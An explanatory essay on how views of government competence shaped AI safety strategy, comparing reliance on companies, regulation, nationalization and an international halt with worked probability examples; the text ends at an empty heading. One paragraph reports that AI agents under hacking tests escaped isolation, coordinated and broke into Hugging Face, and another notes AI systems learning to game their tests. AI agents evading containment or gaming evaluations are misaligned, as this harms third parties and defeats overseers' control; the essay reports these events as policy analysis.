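# Beliefs About Government Competence and How They Shaped AI Safety Strategy

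## What state competence means and why it matters for AI strategy

AI safety strategy concerns who should keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, and how. Supporters of AI safety disagree about how much to rely on governments. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), on the blog Cold Takes, that most ways governments might get involved in AI made him nervous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that only a government-led project could sanely manage superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

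Both writers expected advanced AI to be dangerous. They differ, at least in part, on how well a government would handle a task that no government has yet attempted. In estimating this, it is easy to conflate a government's resources, how well it does a given job, and whether it has the right goals.

### Capacity and competence

State capacity is the staff, expertise, money, information and legal authority a government has to carry out its decisions. Political scientists define it similarly. Hanson and Sigman (2019), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define it as "the ability of state institutions to effectively implement official goals" and deliberately take no view on what those goals should be. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome its makers intend. If two governments adopt the same policy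 for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to achieve it.

Nobody can observe a causal link directly, so Lindvall and Teorell propose to measure the resources that strengthen it, chiefly revenue, skilled officials, and information about the society they govern. They would multiply these resources rather than add them, because a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a hypothetical government that scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 for each (0.63 against 0.50), but a lower product (0.081 against 0.125). A rich state with a large civil service may still know very little about what a handful of AI companies are doing.

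State competence is narrower than state capacity. It is how well a government performs a particular task, so it can be high for one task and low for another. It can also fall well short of what the government's capacity would suggest. Williams (2020) explains this gap in *Beyond State Capacity*. Capacity is a hypothetical potential, whereas a real bureaucracy consists of many people with different incentives, who answer to several political masters whose collective choices keep shifting. A ministry may therefore have the money and engineers for a job and still do it badly. Williams adds that researchers can measure past performance, but discussion of future capacity is inherently speculative. This caution is important for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) because governments have only a short record there. Anyone judging their competence must therefore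 rely heavily on a prior, the probability they gave a claim before seeing the evidence.

How much a government takes on is also separate from how competent it is. Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) distinguishes the scope of a state's activities from its strength in enforcing its own rules. The US government could vastly extend its scope by nationalizing every American AI company without becoming any better at running them.

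### Four abilities

Preventing an AI catastrophe would require at least four abilities: seeing what is happening, deciding in time, carrying out decisions, and keeping secrets. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly describes governance as depending on the capacity to observe, interpret, influence and adapt. It omits secrecy, which is important when the technology is worth stealing.

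A government has to detect dangers before it can respond to them, and one way to do this is pre-deployment testing, which checks an AI model for dangerous abilities before its release. Testing needs officials who understand the systems, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they currently know enough. The paper uses a distinction from Collins and Evans, two scholars of expertise, between interactional expertise, which lets a regulator hold a credible conversation with developers, and contributory expertise, which people have when they can do the work themselves. AI governance today relies on the interactional kind, which starts to become inadequate as systems grow more opaque and learn to game their tests.

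Stronger administration does not guarantee that a government will see AI failures more clearly, either. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) reports that greater digital capacity in government was associated with a lower chance of any publicly visible AI incident. The statistical result is weak, and the paper presents it only as a check on whether its theory is plausible. Still, a country may have few recorded failures because its failures stay out of sight.

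Information is of little use if the decision comes late. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench badly designed measures, while one that waits for more evidence may leave the public exposed. Xavier would have public bodies agree in advance on AI capabilities or patterns of incidents that automatically trigger stricter controls. This would leave less to debate when a decision is urgent, though someone must still judge whether the conditions have been met. Early decisions will also contain mistakes, which is one reason the ability to "course-correct" matters. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* lists this ability alongside adopting and implementing policy.

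A government can get everything right up to a decision and still fail to carry it out. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used a computer model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina's AI council, describes a smaller case in AI policy. One council member told the researchers that the people who had to implement its plans were overwhelmed, and that the pace of some commitments depended on the staff available. Legal authority is a resource too, and another member named litigation as one of the two big challenges for AI. These are a few interviews in one state, but the complaint is familiar in public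 administration.

Keeping secrets mainly means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect that companies on their present course will not have defences that can withstand a foreign state by the time they develop advanced AI. They think the US government might require such security and help provide it. General measures of state capacity are arguably a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Hanson and Sigman divide capacity into raising revenue, coercion and administration, and a state could do well on all three and still fail to keep secrets.

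### Ability is not the same as good aims

A government can have all of these abilities and still use them for bad purposes. Lindvall and Teorell say that the outcome a capable state achieves may be "something sinister". Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. Fukuyama accepts that, under this definition, an authoritarian regime can be well governed and a democracy badly administered.

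The political scientist Bo Rothstein objects that how well a state carries out its policies is hard to separate from what those policies are for. It is hard to call a state well governed because its concentration camp guards are ruthlessly efficient, when guards who took bribes would do less harm. Fukuyama replies that once the definition includes ends, it is hard to know where to stop. Someone who opposed the invasion of Iraq, for example, might have to call the US military a low-quality organisation. He adds that virtually all governments share goals such as education, health and public safety. His reply is weaker for advanced AI, where the goal itself is in dispute. The same excellent testing programme could help one government keep dangerous models off the market and another pick out the best ones for its army.

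Doubts about a government's ability call for different remedies than doubts about its aims. A government that lacks experts can hire them, but if its aims are bad, the new experts make matters worse. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Bullock and colleagues use this idea to argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at every decision-making task, could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

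### Four strategies

A company-centred strategy, often called "lab-centric", relies mainly on the choices, staff and voluntary commitments of leading AI companies to reduce risk. Under regulation, private companies still develop AI but must follow binding rules, and public officials check that they comply. Nationalization puts AI companies or their frontier work under state ownership or direct state command. An international halt is an enforced agreement among major states to stop developing more capable AI.

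Published surveys divide the options slightly differently. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, compare it with a US national project, a "light-touch" world much like the present one, and a stand-off in which rival states slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare cooperative development under regulation, a race for strategic advantage through nationalized or nearly nationalized companies, and a global moratorium. They examine how the best choice depends on how hard it is to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and how many years remain before AI can replace a human remote worker. In their analysis, long timelines favour cooperation, short timelines with fairly easy alignment favour strategic advantage, and very hard alignment favours a moratorium unless timelines are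 long.

To make that comparison, Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle, so they mostly set aside the quality of government. To examine its effect, one has to do the reverse and hold the dangers of AI fixed while varying the government.

### A worked example

Let p be the chance that a government proves competent. The table's probabilities of a good outcome are invented only to show the mechanism.

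| Strategy | If government is competent | If it is not | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-centred | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.05p |
| Regulation | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.35p |
| Nationalization | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.55p |

The last column is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the company-centred strategy, that is 0.30p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.05p. Regulation equals it when 0.15 + 0.35p = 0.25 + 0.05p, which gives p = 1/3. Nationalization equals regulation when 0.05 + 0.55p = 0.15 + 0.35p, which gives p = 1/2. The company-centred strategy therefore scores highest when p is below 1/3, regulation when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nationalization when p is above 1/2.

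Nationalization also overtakes the company-centred strategy at p = 0.4, but regulation does better than both there (0.29 against 0.27), so the crossing matters only if regulation is unavailable, e.g. because a legislature is deadlocked.

The number multiplying p measures how much each strategy depends on a competent state, and it is 0.05 for the company-centred strategy, 0.35 for regulation and 0.55 for nationalization. Three people could accept every figure in the table and still favour different strategies if they put p at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The most pessimistic about government should rely on companies (0.26), the middle one should regulate (0.29), and the most optimistic should nationalize (0.435). Further argument about the dangers of AI would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree about the dangers.

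Someone who distrusts government may still prefer regulation to relying on companies if they also think poorly enough of the companies. If they lower both figures in the companies' row by 0.10, regulation does better at every value of p above zero, so even a person who puts p at only 0.1 should prefer it. Aschenbrenner's position was somewhat similar. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought the start-ups were a worse bet.

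Doubts about a government's aims also affect the 0.60 for nationalization, which is based on the assumption that a competent government would use its control of AI well. If the risk of abuse cuts that figure to 0.50, nationalization no longer beats regulation at any value of p.

An international halt does not fit in the table, because it depends on several governments at once. If two governments each had a 0.6 chance of doing their part, and the chances were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.36. Barnett and Scher also treat the politics of a halt and the technology for enforcing it as separate assumptions, either of which could fail.

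### Limits of the example

A single p is crude even for one government, because competence varies by task. Fukuyama mentions a study that measured capacity across more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, and "islands of excellence" within the Brazilian state that a national average would miss. Someone might give an AI regulator a 0.3 chance of competence and a military-style project 0.6. On the figures in the table, regulation then scores 0.255 and nationalization 0.38, so this person should favor nationalization despite thinking poorly of regulators. However, Hanson and Sigman had difficulty separating the dimensions of capacity in their data, which covered 22 indicators from 1960 to 2015. This suggests that states strong in one respect tend to be strong in others. But this is a pattern across countries, and it is little guide to whether one government will be as good at testing models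 as at guarding them.

Governments can also build competence. Lindvall and Teorell say that every government must choose between spending its resources on present goals and investing in resources for later. Fukuyama gives the example of central banks in the developing world, which perform far better than they did before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because their staff are more professional. In the table, a new testing unit that raised p from 0.30 to 0.40 would change the best strategy from reliance on companies to regulation. It is unclear whether such a unit could mature in time, because administrative skill accumulates slowly while AI continues to advance. AI may also change p. Bullock and colleagues think it could strengthen the state or, if its abilities spread quickly to others, undermine it.

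Finally, p depends partly on the strategy. If a government leaves AI to the companies, the experts and the information stay there too, and officials have few chances to learn. The strategy may then be partly responsible for the incompetence that seems to justify it. Regulation can train capable officials, but it can also end in regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose that p is 0.25 while a government stands aside, but that the work of regulating would raise it to 0.40. Reliance on companies then yields about 0.26 and regulation 0.29, so regulation is the better choice even though the government's present competence is below the threshold of one third.

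## The case for relying on AI companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange led to OpenAI, which its founders announced that December. The emails became public during Musk's legal fight with Altman.

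Neither man argued that governments were unable to regulate AI. Altman promised that the project would "aggressively support" all regulation. In June he suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the new lab was running, and Musk agreed to the whole plan. Earlier that year, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman had called on every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities periodically and, beyond a certain point, to follow compulsory safeguards such as keeping the work on computers with no outside connection. He expected a government that took the matter seriously to have more resources than any private company. But he worried that the US had "broken all trust with the tech community", so a new agency would have to do the job. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded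 the AI company Anthropic, read drafts of the post.

OpenAI's founders thought that nobody could stop AI but that governments could regulate it. They wrote most urgently about the danger of a rival company. Musk told colleagues in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won. Their main safeguard was internal. Altman first proposed by email that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should settle unclear cases about how to use the technology. By November 2015 he was emailing about bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. He gave no reason in either email to expect that a handful of people chosen by the founders would decide well.

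The need for money soon strained this arrangement. OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. By its account, Musk agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, then demanded majority ownership and absolute control, which the others refused. When the dispute reached trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised to keep the company a nonprofit forever, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings in trial*.

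### Karnofsky's reasons for caution about government

Karnofsky's 2023 post makes a more developed case for keeping governments at a distance. He thought people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most, so he favoured actions with limited downsides. This reason applies to companies as much as to governments, but his second reason distinguishes between them. He argued that governments are "stickier", meaning that they find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense.

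An example with invented numbers shows how the two reasons work together. Suppose a safety rule written today has a 0.4 chance of being sound, which would do 10 units of good, and a 0.6 chance of being mistaken, which would do 10 units of harm if the rule stayed in force. For a government that cannot repeal the rule, the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. For a company that drops a mistaken rule early, after only 1 unit of harm, it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. Both know equally little and want the same thing, but only the company can drop the rule. If they knew more, so that the rule had a 0.8 chance of being sound, the expected value would be 6 for the government and 7.8 for the company. The company's advantage would fall from 5.4 to 1.8, so this argument for relying on companies weakens as people learn what good rules look like.

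Karnofsky's third reason was that governments focus too much on building powerful AI before other countries do, and are not receptive enough to the idea that AI could endanger everyone at once. This is a doubt about governments' aims, and he added that it applied to companies too.

None of this implies that governments are incompetent. Karnofsky wanted them to hire and train people who understood the most serious risks, and to gather intelligence on how advanced other countries' AI was, partly so that they would not start a race out of unfounded fear. He also suggested that they fund alignment research through the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spent over $10 billion a year. He thought governments were often better than companies at information security, and could help AI companies with strong security or even enforce it. In effect, he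 was asking governments to build capacity but wait before using most of it, even though officials learn partly by regulating.

### Why the movement did not fight the companies

Many people in AI safety believed that advanced AI might end the world and that more time would help, yet they worked alongside the companies building it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that this was partly because people worried about AI had helped found the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. OpenAI safety researchers had left to start Anthropic with money largely from people who shared their concerns.

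Alexander mainly argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and he conceded that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might allow enough progress in alignment to change the answer. Cooperation also had immediate benefits, because the companies funded safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most of the researchers the AI safety field hoped to recruit liked AI research and might have resented an attack on it.

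He considered asking governments to slow AI down. His main objection was that American rules do not bind China, though he admitted that reaching an agreement with China might be no harder than aligning AI. His case depended little on the quality of the American government. Someone who thought highly of American regulators could still accept his argument if they expected a less careful developer abroad to catch up.

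Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought people had dismissed slowing AI too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she collected the reasons she had heard against it and answered most of them. The table gives the main reasons.

| Reason not to slow AI | Grace's reply |
|---|---|
| Less careful developers would win the race | Racing makes little sense if the winner is likely to die too |
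| The whole world would have to coordinate | People often coordinate without a treaty, through shared information, social norms and similar local laws |
| It would betray friends at AI companies | Many AI researchers fear disaster too, and nobody has a right to endanger the world |
| Any delay would be short | Even a couple of years allows more research and gives politics and public opinion time to change |
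| Safety work goes best when dangerous AI is close | This is plausible, but nobody has shown it decisively |
| Regulators do not understand advanced AI | Slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work |

Grace also objected that people willing to attempt something as ambitious as aligning a superintelligence gave up on political coordination at the first obstacle. She listed valuable technologies that society had slowed out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and a strep A vaccine that US regulators kept out of human trials for decades.

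Her reply about races matters most for the company-centred strategy. She illustrates it with a simple game. A side loses 1 by building AI. If either side builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10. If the world survives, a side that built alone takes 10 from the other. Building alone is therefore worth −1 − 5 + 5 = −1, while each side gets 0 if neither builds. But if the other side is building, joining in is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, so an agreement not to build could hold.

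With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, where d is the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if d is below 45%. Surveyed machine-learning researchers typically put the risk at 5–10%, and at that level the game favours racing. However, Grace points out that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If it counts as a loss of 100, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Two people who agree that a rival is reckless could therefore still disagree about racing, because they differ on how likely or how bad a disaster would be.

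Her reply about ignorant regulators bears on state competence. If the goal is only to slow AI, a clumsy regulator may be good enough, so a low opinion of government is a weak reason to avoid regulation. It is a better reason for people who want rules that restrain careless companies and spare careful ones, because officials would have to tell them apart. Supporters of the company-centred strategy usually wanted the careful companies to stay ahead.

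### How the strategy was meant to work

The strategy had three parts. Safety-minded staff inside the companies would do technical research and argue for caution on important decisions. A careful company with a clear lead could take its time without being overtaken. Companies would make voluntary commitments that others could copy and legislators could later turn into law.

Grace doubted the first part. She thought people overrated the importance of having someone who shares their values in a given job, especially if superhuman AI would pursue its own goals no matter who switched it on. Still, she wrote that she would "pay a lot to be in the room".

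The third part took its clearest form in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. If tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft, or pause if it could not do so in time. Anthropic (2026) says the company had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching new models and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would give it evidence to show governments, and that governments would help put safeguards in place by the time these became too demanding for one company.

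Supporters did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by someone who had helped develop the idea, argued that good policies could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation. In the comments on Karnofsky's later post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender wrote that the policies had always depended heavily on becoming regulation.

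Some of this worked. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. They also say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Anthropic, these laws require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This is a real achievement for a voluntary policy, but a requirement to publish a plan is much weaker than a requirement to stop when safeguards are missing.

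The strategy also needed government for security. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Relying on companies thus depended on a competent state more than the first section's worked example assumed. If the strategy's chance of a good outcome is 0.35 with a competent government and 0.20 without one, instead of the example's 0.30 and 0.25, regulation becomes the better choice once the chance that government is competent exceeds one quarter, rather than one third.

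### How well companies have governed themselves

A weak government is a reason to rely on companies only if the companies would do better. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The following March, OpenAI said an outside law firm had found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Still, Altman's 2015 plan relied on a board that could overrule the company's managers, and this board could not keep him out once employees and a major investor opposed its decision.

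In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its own safety policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if the company cannot keep risks acceptably low. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also added nonbinding public safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

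Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was using Alexander's argument about careful companies falling behind to explain why it would not promise to stop.

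How big a change this was depends on what Anthropic had promised. Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to pass a danger threshold. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Others had taken the promise more literally. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe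 it broke its commitments.

The episode also tests Karnofsky's argument about stickiness. Anthropic found problems with its rules and changed them, as he thought companies could. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. But the same flexibility lets a company drop a good rule when it becomes expensive. In the earlier example, with a 0.8 chance that a rule is sound, a company that abandons sound rules a quarter of the time can expect 0.75 × 8 − 0.2 = 5.8, slightly less than the government's 6. If that chance is only 0.4, the company still does much better than the government (2.4 against −2). Flexibility is therefore most valuable while the rules are mostly guesswork, and Anthropic had some reason to think its thresholds were mostly guesswork.

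Williams and Freund add that if the problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In October 2026, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would eventually like in law (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Voluntary commitments can lead to law, but a company that helps write the law may weaken stricter rules elsewhere.

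The most serious known failure of control happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. California later sued the company over its safeguards. People disagree about whether warning shots lead governments to act well, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used the pandemic to argue that they may not. The incident shows that a leading company with its own safety staff failed to contain its own systems during a test, but one incident cannot show that a government laboratory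 would have been safer.

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories include safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator who had read a draft of Altman's 2015 post on regulation, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

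People who disagree about so much probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how safe Anthropic is compared with its rivals. The sale of shares raised more than $81 billion and gave the company public investors who would lose money if it paused.

Anthropic had already answered parts of the accusation. It had explained the change to its pledges in February, and Cimino had defended its work on legislation in October. On racing, AI company leaders generally say they cannot stop the technology but can develop it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether that can justify building something so dangerous. He argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice.

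Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what is needed. The alternatives he has in mind are mostly other companies. Anthropic's greater care is a good reason to prefer it to its rivals, but it does not show that a company would handle the danger better than a government. Anthropic now says that effective government action is necessary.

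## The case for regulation and government expertise

Supporters of regulation agree with sceptics that few officials understand frontier AI and that AI companies can pay specialists many times a public salary. But they think that governments oversee AI badly largely because nobody has made it their job, and that officials would learn by doing it.

### How a mandate could build competence

Supporters of regulation hope that a law will give an agency a duty, such as reviewing companies' safety tests, and that this duty will justify a budget for hiring specialists. With the legal power to demand documents, the specialists would learn things that companies otherwise keep to themselves, and this knowledge would help the agency write better rules.

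Drug regulation offers a partial precedent. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how US drug companies have, since 1992, paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trials. The FDA now also reviews medical devices that use AI, and had authorized more than 1,250 of them by early 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the agency's accountability as strong, partly because it can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorization. But most of these devices were narrow systems, about three quarters were for radiology, and none used generative AI. The FDA's example shows that a mandate can produce expertise, but not that the expertise would keep up with general-purpose systems.

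The sequence can also stop at its first step. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that the rule would have required roughly five companies to each send an email every few months, and says that none of them objected to the basic idea. But the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant mainly for emergencies, and some conservatives disputed that use. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The rule's legal authority was weak from the start, so it could fail even if everyone involved was competent.

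Doubts about the separate steps also compound. The four steps lead from a mandate to money, then to staff, then to information, and finally to better rules. If each step had an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), the whole sequence would work only about 41% of the time.

### If regulation is coming anyway

Shortly after Biden signed that order in 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued that substantial regulation would come by default. He pointed to the order, a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected the attention to grow, because people often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and people naturally don't want AI to kill everyone. Many stories about AI catastrophe instead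 assumed what he called an inattentive humanity, which would ignore the danger until it was too late. He gave a 60–90% chance that the US would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

If Barnett was right, effort spent on getting any regulation at all was partly wasted, and people worried about AI should work on the quality of regulation. His example of poor regulation was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for people who infringed no copyright, and which may have discouraged research on computer security. He feared hasty rules of this kind more than having no rules, so he preferred cautious policymaking with expert advice to broad public campaigns.

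Events since then have only partly supported Barnett's forecast. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone cites the remark to show how quickly political interest can fall. However, several US states passed laws on frontier AI, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The forecast runs to 2035, so it may still come true.

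Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends writing policies before there is political demand for them, so that they are ready if an accident or a startling new AI ability revives interest. Her approach serves Barnett's aim but doesn't depend on his optimism. It would leave less to draft in the weeks after a disaster, when governments are most likely to make hasty rules.

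### Capacity first, heavy rules later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its dangers will be or how best to handle them, and that its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. They also assume that the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late.

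They would first require companies to publish their safety plans and report more sensitive details privately to the government, with audits to follow. They also want protection for whistleblowers, more government testing and better security for model weights. They think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify the cost, but they are much more cautious about burdening innovation.

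Staff are the hardest resource to get. Winter and Bullock attribute this to low pay, slow hiring and a lack of urgency. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency, and a change to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act so that agencies can borrow AI specialists from companies. Fellowships already do some of this on a small scale. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows bring knowledge that an office could not otherwise afford, along with the outlook of those who select and pay them. Horizon's early funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, and critics complained in 2023 that its fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to that funder's concerns.

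Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who are given powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that testing models or collecting reports gives officials little power to abuse. This reply is persuasive for testing units, but less so for the stricter controls that the units are meant to prepare for.

Timing is a bigger problem for their strategy. A government that postpones heavy rules must notice when it needs them and then pass them quickly, but Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in the US in 2023. An agency full of experts could recognise a dangerous model and still have no power to stop its release. Like Xavier, they suggest rules with triggers set in advance. But someone must choose the triggers years ahead, and Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at predicting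 technology. The strategy is therefore safest if there are months or years of clear warning.

### Rules that can change

Karnofsky worried that governments struggle to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. Two standard remedies are sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and delegated standards, which let an agency update the details without a new law.

In the earlier example, a sound rule did 10 units of good and a mistaken one did 10 units of harm if it stayed in force. Suppose a sunset clause ends either rule after it has done 3 units of good or harm.

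| | Rule has a 0.4 chance of being sound | Rule has a 0.8 chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| Sunset, and the legislature renews only sound rules | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Sunset, and a deadlocked legislature renews nothing | −0.6 | 1.8 |

A sunset clause helps, whether the original rules were guesswork or probably right, if the legislature can tell good rules from bad ones and still pass laws. If the legislature is deadlocked, the rules lapse, which limits the damage from guesswork but loses most of the value of rules that were probably right. If it renews everything out of habit, the clause is no better than a permanent rule. Expiry also gives companies a regular chance to lobby for weaker rules.

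Delegating to an agency lets rules change without a vote in the legislature. Winter and Bullock illustrate the value of this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the bill passed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. However, earlier versions of the bill had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups, so the bill became rigid partly because people did not trust an agency with the flexibility.

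Courts can also limit delegation to agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies as neutral technical overseers. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Letting an agency rewrite its standards every year does little to fix the stickiness of regulation if each revision leads to a lawsuit or each new president reverses the last one's standards.

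### How doubts about the state changed SB 1047

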